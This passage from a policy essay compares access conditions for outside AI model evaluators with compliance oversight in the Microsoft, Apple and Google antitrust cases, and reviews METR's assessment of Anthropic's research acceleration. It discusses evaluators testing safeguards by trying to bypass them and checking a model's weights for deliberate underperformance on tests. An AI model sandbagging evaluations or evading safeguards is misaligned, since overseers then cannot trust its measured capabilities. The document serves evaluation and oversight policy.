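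The report identifies seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about its training to reproduce it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. An evaluator could expose secrets by accident, lose her login details to a hacker, or keep access after it should have ended. Any of these might eventually help someone use the model to cause harm, which the report lists as an eighth column in its matrix of access types and risks.

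A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" that it contributes little. This is part of the matrix:

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending requests and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
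| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect to revise them.

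The matrix helps in choosing safeguards, but a developer could easily misuse it to justify a refusal. It rates sending requests "high" for the risk of bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already send requests. The relevant risk is the additional risk from the evaluator. The matrix also puts activations and weights in the same row, although reading a few activations through an API does not give someone the model the way copying the weights would. An evaluator who asks only for activations should not face conditions designed to prevent theft of the weights.

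The evidence that evaluators cause harm is thin. The report says that its examples do not necessarily involve evaluations, and most do not. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A single leak like this cannot be undone once thousands of people have downloaded the file.

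### Evaluators' terms under the same test

The Commission designed its test for a dominant company under a binding order, whereas most AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily. But developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", so they need to justify any condition that undercuts that promise. The test's first step has to change, because evaluators are not trying to compete. It should be to determine whether the condition could stop an evaluator from finding or reporting a danger.

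**Short access windows.** Developers have reason to limit how long access lasts, because they want to release models on time and avoid leaving unused accounts open. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically and time limits on attempts to break safeguards. These concerns justify setting an end date, but they don't justify an early one. A login that expires every evening and renews every morning protects the developer at least as well as a three-day test, while letting the evaluator work for a month.

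An evaluator who finds a working attack should keep it secret while the developer fixes the problem. She should also protect the details of how the company trains its models. But a confidentiality clause that covers everything she learns goes too far, because it would also stop her from telling readers which tests she could not run.

A developer can reasonably check a draft for trade secrets and dangerous instructions before publication. A right to remove anything non-public, like the one Anthropic had over METR's report, is much broader than that purpose requires, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. The developer should have to name the harm that would come from publishing each passage it wants removed. It should also have a deadline, so that it can't keep a finding from being published by not replying.

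**Bans on certain research.** Developers' standard customer terms often forbid bypassing safeguards, but testing safeguards means trying to bypass them. The terms also commonly forbid training a competing model on the outputs. That ban protects against distillation, which is training a copy of a model on a large number of its answers, and an evaluator loses nothing by accepting it. However, distillation and evaluation can look the same to the developer because both involve thousands of systematic requests. The contract should therefore restrict how the evaluator uses the answers rather than how many she collects.

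**Legal protection.** Without explicit permission, an evaluator who tests safeguards risks losing her account or being sued. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Hurel and colleagues include safe harbours and liability waivers among their recommended contract terms, but say little about how they should work. The promise should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a suspension can end a test in minutes. It should depend on how she conducted the research, not on whether the developer likes the result. A developer can waive only its own claims. If the model attacks somebody else's computer during a test, that computer's owner can still sue, so she also needs a closed test environment and probably insurance.

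A developer has no obvious legitimate interest in leaving this risk with an evaluator it has invited. It may worry that criminals will pose as researchers, but it can limit the protection to people who register in advance.

### A justified condition

An evaluator wants to study a model's weights and activations for signs that it deliberately performs badly on tests. The developer agrees but requires her to work at its offices, on machines that block copying of the weights. It records her sessions, and her login expires every evening.

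These conditions slow her work, and the recordings could show the developer what she is looking for. The interest in preventing theft is legitimate and serious, because the RUSI matrix rates the risk of model theft from this access as "high" and a stolen copy could run anywhere without safeguards. A confidentiality clause would not be enough, because it lets the developer sue after a leak, when the weights are already public. An API would be a milder alternative if her experiment needed only activations, but she needs the weights as well.

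The conditions are therefore necessary, and they are proportionate if the outside evaluator can bring her own software, take her measurements home after a security check, and get extra days for any time she loses to the procedures. Recordings of her work should go to the security staff and not to the team that trains the model, which could otherwise use them to prepare the next version for her tests. With those limits, the developer should be allowed to insist on the conditions.

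### An unjustified condition

Another developer bars everyone who tests its model from working with competitors' models for a year, saying that evaluators might pass its secrets to a competitor.

The interest is again legitimate, but the condition does far more damage. Suppose an evaluation organisation has twelve specialists, each test needs four, and every developer imposes the same rule. After testing models from three developers, the organisation has nobody left for a fourth. Each specialist also sees only one company's models, so she cannot easily tell whether a strange result is common across the industry or specific to that company.

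The rule does little for the developer, because evaluators test other companies' models but do not build them, and a confidentiality clause already forbids them to pass on what they learned. The rule fails for much the same reasons as Microsoft's ban on engineers. A narrower rule could be justified. If a specialist has studied how the developer trains its models, it could reasonably ask her not to join a competitor's training team for six months, though she could still test that competitor's models.

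## Why firms degrade access, and what their internal records showed

A firm may impose an unnecessary condition, such as a one-year ban on other work, to keep outsiders away, or an overcautious lawyer may have added it. Economic theory can show when a firm would profit from giving outsiders poor access, but the best evidence of whether it did so deliberately usually comes from its internal records.

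### When poor access pays

A firm that sells network access to companies it competes with for customers may deliberately make that access slow or unreliable. Economists call this sabotage, or non-price discrimination, because the firm worsens the service without changing the price.

Sabotage has a cost, because a rival that loses customers buys less access. The firm comes out ahead only if enough of those customers switch to its own product. Let *a* be the profit it makes on access for each customer a rival serves, *m* the profit on each customer it serves itself, and *d* the share of the rival's lost customers who switch to it. Sabotage pays when:

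d × m > a

For example, a telephone company might make a monthly profit of $5 on each line it rents to a rival and $20 on each customer of its own. If it mishandles the rival's orders and 1,000 of the rival's customers leave, it loses $5,000 a month on the rented lines. If 400 of those customers switch to the company, it gains $8,000 and is $3,000 better off. If only 200 switch, it gains $4,000 and is $1,000 worse off. The company breaks even when 25% of them switch ($5 divided by $20).

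The risk of a penalty can make sabotage unprofitable. If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching each month's sabotage, the fine for that month must exceed $30,000 to outweigh a $3,000 gain.

Economides (1998), in *The Incentive for Non-Price Discrimination by an Input Monopolist*, found that a monopolist with its own retail business has a strong incentive to raise its rivals' costs, sometimes even when its retail business is less efficient than theirs. Sibley and Weisman (1998), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, found less reason for concern when the monopolist has only just entered the retail market. It still earns most of its money by selling access, so driving its rivals' customers away may hurt it more than it helps.

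*Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage* (Beard, Kaserman and Mayo, 2001) linked the incentive for sabotage to regulation of the access price. A monopolist that can charge what it likes for access can profit from its rivals' sales, so it has less reason to prevent them. If a regulator cuts the telephone company's profit on a rented line from $5 to $1, the company needs only 5% of the customers its rivals lose to switch to it for sabotage to be profitable. Cheap access therefore helps rivals but also makes sabotage more tempting. Authorities should probably check quality most carefully where access is free or nearly free, as it is for iPhone features under the Digital Markets Act.

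In *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, Mandy (2000) reviewed the theoretical work and concluded that only data could show whether sabotage is profitable in a given market. It depends on the profit from access, how efficient the rivals are and how closely the products compete. New York's local telephone market was close to the worst case, because Bell Atlantic served most customers itself and a customer who gave up on a rival was likely to stay with Bell Atlantic or return to it.

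The Telecommunications Act of 1996 happened to create a test. GTE, another large local telephone company, also had to open its network, but unlike the Bell companies it could sell long-distance service immediately. In *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* (2001), Mini compared how the companies treated new competitors and found that GTE cooperated less. Any such comparison has to allow for GTE's more rural territory, but the result is what the theory predicts, because the Bell companies had a reward to lose and GTE did not. It also fits the timing of Bell Atlantic's lost orders, which were at their worst after it had won approval.

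### The same calculation for an AI developer

An AI developer earns little or nothing from evaluators' access, and it wins no customers when an evaluator gives up. But a bad finding could delay a release or damage its reputation. A good finding from a respected evaluator gives the developer credibility that it can't get from its own tests.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious problem. An evaluator with full access would find the problem 80% of the time, and one with limited access would find it 30% of the time. A bad finding delays the release and costs the developer $200 million. A clean report is worth $30 million after full access and $20 million after limited access. Full access costs an extra $5 million in staff time and security.

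With full access, there is an 8% chance of a bad finding and a 92% chance of a clean report, so the developer's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is:

0.92 × 30 − 0.08 × 200 − 5 = 6.6

With limited access it is:

0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 200 = 13.4

The developer does better by limiting access. Two changes to the assumptions reverse this.

| Assumption | Expected gain from full access | Expected gain from limited access |
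| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers barely notice the limits | $6.6 million | $13.4 million |
| Readers notice, so a clean report after limited access is worth only $5 million | $6.6 million | −$1.2 million |
| Readers barely notice, but a missed problem later costs $150 million on average | $3.6 million | $2.9 million |

In the second row, the evaluator has told readers what she could not test, and they have discounted her report accordingly. A right to publish the limits on access therefore informs readers and makes limited access less attractive to the developer. In the third row, the developer expects to pay for problems it fails to catch, so it has its own reason to want a thorough test. That reason is weaker if most of the harm would fall on other people.

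The first row can apply even if nobody at the developer intends any harm. A manager who thinks a three-day test is good enough and doesn't want to spend another $5 million gets the same result as one who wants to hide something.

### Apple's links

*Epic v. Apple* is a rare case in which a judge could read how a company had decided to comply with her order. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, objected to Apple's rules for iPhone apps. Apple charged developers a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases inside an app and did not let the app tell customers they could pay elsewhere. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's case but barred Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead customers to other ways of paying.

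The order took effect in January 2024, after the first round of appeals. Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a click, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026). Apple also limited developers to a single plain text link and warned customers before they left the app.

On a $10 purchase inside the app, Apple takes $3 and the developer keeps $7. On the same purchase through a link, Apple takes $2.70. If a payment company charges another 3%, the developer again keeps $7, and it probably also loses some customers who turn back at the warning. Few developers used the links. When a customer did follow one, Apple lost 30 cents instead of the $3 it would have lost if it charged no commission on links. As the theory would predict, Apple could still set its price and protected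 its revenue mainly that way.

On the public facts alone, Apple could plausibly have been charging for its technology under an order that did not mention commissions. After hearings in 2024, Gonzalez Rogers made Apple produce its internal documents about the decision. Her April 2025 opinion relied heavily on them.

The documents showed that Apple had considered charging nothing. Phil Schiller, the executive in charge of the App Store, argued against a commission, but Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with the finance team. Apple had justified its 27% commission with a consultants' study, but the judge found that it had chosen the commission before it had the study. She also found that a finance executive had lied under oath about when Apple made the decision. One employee, discussing the warning to customers, favoured the words "external website" because the phrase "sounds scary, so execs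 will love it".

Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for wilfully violating the order, barred it from charging any commission on the links, and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. Apple denied violating the order. The records were damaging because they contradicted Apple's explanation in court and showed that senior staff knew of a less restrictive option. A memo about protecting revenue would not have proved much by itself, since every company tries to protect its revenue.

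In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the contempt finding but thought a complete ban on commissions went too far. It said Apple is entitled to "some compensation" for the intellectual property it uses to make linked purchases possible (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). Apple's fee may also cover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the purchases, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. The Ninth Circuit left Gonzalez Rogers to set the amount. In May 2026 Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the ruling (The Next Web, 2026).

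At the end of June the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on one question, whether a court may hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). In its reply brief, Apple (2026) quoted the Ninth Circuit's admission that the order's text "does not address commissions at all". Epic answered that a commission with a "prohibitive effect" on links violates the order's text as well as its spirit, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026).

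Apple has a reasonable point about fair warning. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, points out that most federal appeals courts limit contempt to violations of an order's clear text, partly because the penalties can be severe. But if that rule prevails, a firm can search an order for whatever the judge forgot to prohibit. An order would then have to name the likely ways around it, including fees, warnings and delays.

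### Obstruction, neglect and difficulty

The American Microsoft court reached a milder conclusion about a much longer delay. Judge Kollar-Kotelly found no wilful pattern of violations, but Page and Childers explain that she could still extend the judgments because she treated the delay as "changed circumstances". An authority that wants more time or better documents can therefore often avoid the question of intent, which matters much more when it wants to punish someone.

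Suppose a firm delivers its description of the login six months late. It may have withheld the document on purpose. It may have given the job to one overworked writer and forgotten about it. Or the login may have grown over fifteen years until nobody fully understood it. An outsider sees the same delay in each case, but the firm's internal records should differ.

| Record | Obstruction | Neglect | Real difficulty |
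| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | A manager refuses more writers after hearing what the delay will do to rivals | Nobody answers the request for more writers | The firm adds skilled people and still misses the date |
| Drafts | A finished document sits unsent | No draft exists until an outsider complains | There are many drafts, and tests keep exposing mistakes |
| The firm's own server team | Received the same information months earlier | Asks colleagues whenever it needs something | Struggles with the same gaps |
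| Choice of options | Managers compare options by how far they discourage outsiders | Managers never discuss the matter | Engineers argue about how to describe the system |

The public evidence on Microsoft fits a mixture of neglect and difficulty. The company assigned far too few people at first, but even when it later had hundreds of staff on the work, they overlooked protocols. Apple's records look much more like the first column.

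Neglect and obstruction can also overlap. A firm that profits from a delay has little reason to hurry, so it can get the benefits of sabotage without anyone deciding to sabotage the work. In such cases the most useful record is the first written warning that the work was going badly, together with the reply, because a manager who did nothing after a warning has a much weaker excuse than one who never received it.

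A rough calculation shows why lateness is poor evidence of intent. Suppose an authority initially puts the chance of obstruction at 20%, and of neglect and difficulty at 40% each. Suppose also that the document would be late 90% of the time under obstruction, 80% under neglect and 60% under difficulty. If it arrives late, the chance of obstruction rises only to about 24%.

Suppose investigators would find a finished but unsent document in 30% of late cases that involved obstruction and in 1% of the others. Finding one would raise the chance of obstruction from 24% to about 91%, while finding none would lower it only to about 19%. The absence of such a document is therefore weak evidence of good faith, especially at a company whose staff expect a judge to read their emails.

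### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the closest AI counterpart, although Anthropic invited METR in and nobody had accused it of breaking an order. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

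METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmark results. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

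METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and judged that the report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

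The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what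 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Like Apple's documents, the two versions of the August report let an outsider compare what a company told the public with what it had written privately. But they don't show an intent to mislead. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, and Anthropic itself gave METR the private version. The public sentence did leave out the company's doubt about the one number that had consequences under the policy. Careless summarising or a preference for the more comfortable wording could explain the omission. Earlier drafts of the sentence, with the comments on them, would probably show which.

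In its May review of the February report, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. So Anthropic had been warned about this before it wrote the August report.

### The redactions

The public cannot examine most of what persuaded METR, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but could not describe covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most alarming conclusion, and the public has very little of the evidence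 for it.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and it gave the House of Commons committee much the same reason. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

The reason is plausible, because a description of which research methods worked, and where the work still gets stuck, would help a competitor. Anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want every developer to have it. METR still published its estimate and its criticism of the August report, so the redactions did not suppress the unwelcome conclusion. The missing evidence might even have strengthened METR's case if it had been included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that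 its full argument is stronger than the published one.

But "could accelerate other developers" can cover nearly any informative fact about research, embarrassing or not. An independent reader with access to the removed passages could check whether they contained the kind of information Anthropic described.

By contrast, an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Evaluators who see less have fewer secrets to publish, so the lack of redactions does not mean Anthropic was more open in October. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness unless readers also know how much access the evaluators had.

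### What a reader can still check

Readers can redo some of the public analysis. If they distrust the 1.9 figure, they can fit a different trend to the points on METR's chart, and may well get a number nearer 1.4. But they have to trust the chart's scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to see without those scores. METR also had to take the scores partly on trust, since it worked from records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

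She can also check whether the published numbers fit together, as Cotra tries to do. Suppose a third of normal progress comes from more computing power and two thirds from better methods. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour must speed up by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about 6. Cotra allows a range of roughly 4 to 9, and thinks the current figure may be nearer 10 because easy improvements run out.

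Anthropic's staff estimated, in informal polls on the company's messaging system, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The polls' agreement with the modeled estimate is mildly reassuring, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and different assumptions about experiments would make the modeled estimate quite different.

If Anthropic later releases the models behind the internal scores, outsiders can check the scores better by running the same benchmarks. Results close to the published ones would support the trend, but they would not measure how much of it was due to AI.

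METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which that person declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. These disclosures let readers allow for possible bias, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that these pressures did not silence it.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, which left a gap unrelated to redaction. The work may have proved too difficult or too slow, or someone may have disliked the likely result. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need to know who made the decision, what they had been told about the early results, and whether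 Anthropic later finished the calculation for its own use.

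## Who verifies, with what powers, and what failure costs

To find out why a company dropped an awkward check, an outsider needs either the company's cooperation or the power to demand its records. In the US antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of experts had that power because Microsoft had agreed to it in a settlement. The European Commission gave a trustee similar power without Microsoft's agreement, and a court struck that power down in 2007.

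### The committee Microsoft agreed to

The plaintiffs chose one member of the three-person US Technical Committee, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, members had to be experts in software design who had not worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year. They could not work for any of these companies for two years after leaving the committee.

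Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office on its campus. Members could interview any employee, copy any document, read Microsoft's source code, and enter any building or use any system that employees could. Microsoft paid the members and any staff the plaintiffs approved. It could ask the court to reduce a bill, but it had to prove the bill was unreasonable and would normally owe the committee's legal costs even if it won. This made disputing bills an expensive way to slow the committee down.

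Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, credit much of the committee's success to this access. They describe how the committee installed software at Microsoft's facilities to monitor network traffic and tested Windows Vista before its release. Some contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have an interest in strict supervision of Google. Even with this access, the committee took more than eight years to finish, but its consultants could not have searched the Windows code for missing protocols without it.

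The committee worked for the plaintiffs and reported to them every six months. Page and Childers describe it as the plaintiffs' instrument rather than a neutral arbiter of disputes. Its members could not make public statements or testify, and the plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence in an enforcement case. If the committee had discovered that Microsoft was hiding a login protocol, the plaintiffs would have had to prove it with their own documents or witnesses.

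That rule probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk. But because of it, the public learned about the committee's work mainly from status reports written by the plaintiffs and Microsoft. This was tolerable because the plaintiffs could go to court. An AI evaluator without a regulator's backing would have little influence if she could not publish.

### Why the court struck down the trustee's powers

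Neil Barrett, the European trustee, had a more independent role on paper. According to Out-Law's *European Commission defends role of Microsoft Trustee*, he was supposed to monitor Microsoft on his own initiative, under the Commission's supervision, and Microsoft had to give him access to the staff and information he needed.

Microsoft complained that the trustee had held "inappropriate" meetings with its rivals. The Commission replied that he needed to hear from the companies that would use the documents as well as from Microsoft's engineers. The reply is convincing, because a trustee who spoke only to Microsoft could hardly form an independent view. But most of his communications with the Commission counted as internal documents, so Microsoft could not easily check what its rivals had told him.

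Microsoft challenged the whole 2004 decision, and on 17 September the Court of First Instance (2007) ruled against it on nearly everything except the trustee. The European Commission's *Commission Decision on the deletion of Article 7 of Decision 2007/53/EC* (2009) quotes the court's reasons.

The court objected first to the trustee's powers. The 2004 decision called for a trustee who could access Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code "independently of the Commission". But the regulation that governed the Commission's investigations gave those powers to the Commission alone. The Commission could hire an expert to advise it, but could not delegate its power to investigate.

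An expert who must describe in advance what he is looking for will find fewer things he did not expect. Suppose Barrett suspected the documents left out the rule for locking an account after too many wrong passwords. With the powers the Commission had wanted for him, he could have gone to Microsoft, questioned the engineers and read the code. As an adviser without those powers, he would have had to explain his suspicion to the Commission, which would have asked Microsoft for the material and passed him the answer.

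The principle behind the ruling is still sound. Someone who can enter a company's offices and read its secrets exercises public power, and an authority should answer for how that person uses it.

The court also objected that no provision allowed the Commission to make a company pay for the monitoring of its own compliance. The Commission had to reimburse Microsoft for the trustee's costs and pay for his later work from the EU budget.

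In March 2009 the Commission abolished the post. It said that EU procurement rules did not suit a permanent trustee with his own staff and equipment, and that it could get advice of similar quality by hiring technical experts "from time to time". The advice may well have been as good, but an expert on a short contract mostly answers the questions the Commission thinks to ask, whereas Barrett had been expected to find problems himself.

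The ruling did little damage to the Microsoft case, because the Commission accepted the documents a month later and Barrett had already done most of his work. Companies could also still agree to a trustee. The Commission regularly accepts trustees, paid by the companies, as part of the promises companies make to get a merger approved. France's competition authority also used a trustee to monitor Google's promises to news publishers. According to Arnao and colleagues, the authority later fined Google for breaking those promises, partly because Google had failed to cooperate with the trustee. The fine, in March 2024, was €250 million.

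### The Google search committee

An American court can create such a committee even when the company objects to the committee's powers. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. His judgment of 5 December 2025, which the US Department of Justice has published, requires Google to share some of its search data with approved rivals and supply them with search results and advertisements. A five-person technical committee helps enforce the judgment.

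The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three selects the other two. The committee has much the same access as its Microsoft predecessor, and the judgment names Google's algorithms as well as its source code. It also closes some gaps:

- The committee must alert the plaintiffs if Google seems to be getting around the judgment's purpose, as well as when it seems to be breaking the terms.
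- Late payment of the committee's bills is itself a violation. If Google disputes a bill, it must put the money in escrow.
- For the first three years, the committee reports every three months instead of every six.

In return, Google can object in court to any recommendation about how to interpret the judgment. Mehta's opinion shows that he was wary of having to settle minor disputes. Both sides assured him that they would bring him only the most important ones, but he wrote that he was sceptical.

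#### Progress in 2026

The judgment called for a full committee within 60 days, by early February 2026. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January, but they could not start until they had signed contracts, and the negotiations lasted until 30 March.

The government and Google disagreed about the pay and terms of the oversight panel's members. According to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026), the government wanted full-time members who would serve for three years, with salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members who would serve for one year, with pay closer to that of expert witnesses. It expected most of the work to come in the first year, which is plausible. But members who had to renegotiate their pay with Google every year might hesitate to annoy it. Law360's *DOJ Allowed To Dictate Pay,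 Term Of Google Search Watchers* reported that Judge Mehta sided with the government on the main terms.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) reports that, as of 4 May, the committee had set up a company, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and started on a budget. It could not yet read any source code, because Google had sent a first draft of the necessary agreement only on 14 April. Google had also gone more than a month without answering a request for basic information about security standards or naming an employee the committee could interview about them.

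The report comes from Google's opponents, but it includes facts in Google's favour. On 27 April the committee demanded documents about Google's existing supply contracts, and the first batch arrived within four days. Google paid the committee's first invoices in 20 days.

Mehta later approved the last two members, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and the technology executive CJ Saretto, Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs expected rivals to get data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. That would roughly match the court's expectations, because Mehta had allowed a year to set up the committee and its procedures. But the wait would also take up about a sixth of the judgment's six-year term, while AI is quickly changing the market.

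In a separate dispute, Google wanted its lawyers to see everything from third parties that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. Mehta's order of 29 May 2026 limited them to material that the committee had relied on for the important parts of its reasoning, because he feared that companies would otherwise hold back information. A rival's business plan gets more protection, since Google's lawyers can see it only if they believe in good faith that they need it. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that in June, however, Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee itself.

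By August the two sides were working out what staff could do after leaving. The judgment bars staff from working for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) includes a proposed list of competitors, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, with a procedure for requesting exceptions. The restriction makes sense, but an AI engineer who joins the committee gives up a year of work at most of the leading American developers. An AI regulator would have the same trouble recruiting, which may be the best argument for the high salaries.

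| Verifier | Who chose it | Who paid | Access to staff and code | Whom it served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Technical Committee | Plaintiffs and Microsoft, one member each; those two chose the third | Microsoft, by agreement | Both, directly | The plaintiffs |
| European trustee, 2005–2009 | The Commission, from Microsoft's list | Microsoft until the 2007 ruling, then the EU | Both, until the ruling removed his independent powers | The Commission |
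| European contract experts, from 2009 | The Commission | The EU | Through the Commission | The Commission |
| Google technical committee | Federal government, Colorado group and Google, one each; those three choose two more | Google, by court order | Both, once the source-code agreement is signed | The plaintiffs |

In both American cases, the company paid but the plaintiffs approved the staff. That approval matters more than who pays, because a company has much less influence over a verifier it pays if it cannot choose her staff, cut her budget or end her contract.

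### The missing browser screen

In December 2009, nine months after it abolished the trustee, the Commission settled another case against Microsoft without appointing a new trustee. The case was about Internet Explorer, the web browser that came with Windows. Microsoft promised that for five years, European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default browser would see a screen offering a choice of browsers. The Commission made the promise legally binding, but Microsoft was to report on its own compliance.

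The choice screen started to appear in March 2010. In 2011 Microsoft issued Service Pack 1, a large update to Windows 7. The software that decided which PCs needed the screen did not recognise the updated version, and Microsoft's engineers had not realised they needed to change the software. From May 2011 until July 2012, PCs with the update did not get the screen.

In December 2011, about seven months into the failure, Microsoft sent the Commission a compliance report. It later said it had believed then that every relevant PC was getting the screen. The Commission learned otherwise from outsiders and contacted Microsoft in the summer of 2012. Microsoft then confirmed the fault and began distributing a fix within days. It first estimated that about 28 million PCs had missed the screen. The Commission later put the number of affected EU users at 15 million.

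Nothing public suggests that Microsoft did this deliberately, so the failure shows how self-reporting can go wrong even when the company is honest. The people who wrote the report relied on the same mistaken belief as the engineers. A tester who set up one European PC with the latest update each month would probably have noticed the problem within weeks, without source code or special powers, at a cost of a few hundred euros.

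In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each affected user. It was the Commission's first fine for breaking a binding promise of this kind. The fine could have been as high as 10% of Microsoft's annual turnover but was about 1%, partly because Microsoft had cooperated. Joaquín Almunia, then the Commission's competition chief, conceded that the Commission had perhaps been naive to leave the monitoring to Microsoft.

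The fine did not compensate the users or the makers of the browsers they might have chosen. It presumably made Microsoft more careful, but a monthly check would have prevented most of the harm.

### Daily penalties

The Commission's main enforcement tool in the dispute over the protocol documents was the periodic penalty payment, a fine that grows with each day of non-compliance. The Commission sets a deadline and a maximum daily rate. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission has to investigate and adopt another decision that fixes the total. New York's automatic bill credits for poor telephone service worked much faster.

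In November 2005 the Commission threatened to fine Microsoft up to €2 million a day from 15 December unless it supplied complete and accurate documents and offered them on reasonable terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft for continued non-compliance* (2006), supplying the documents was the more important duty, because nobody could build a compatible server without them. The Commission therefore set the penalty for failing to supply them at €1.5 million a day.

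The first fine was €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006. The Commission also raised the possible fine for further non-compliance to €3 million a day from 31 July.

In February 2008 the Commission imposed another €899 million on Microsoft, this time for charging unreasonable royalties. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012) reports that the General Court cut this by about 4%, to €860 million, because the Commission had tolerated the open-source restrictions. Microsoft failed to overturn the finding that 166 of the 173 technologies in the documents were not innovative.

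| Failure | Period | Days | Final penalty | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
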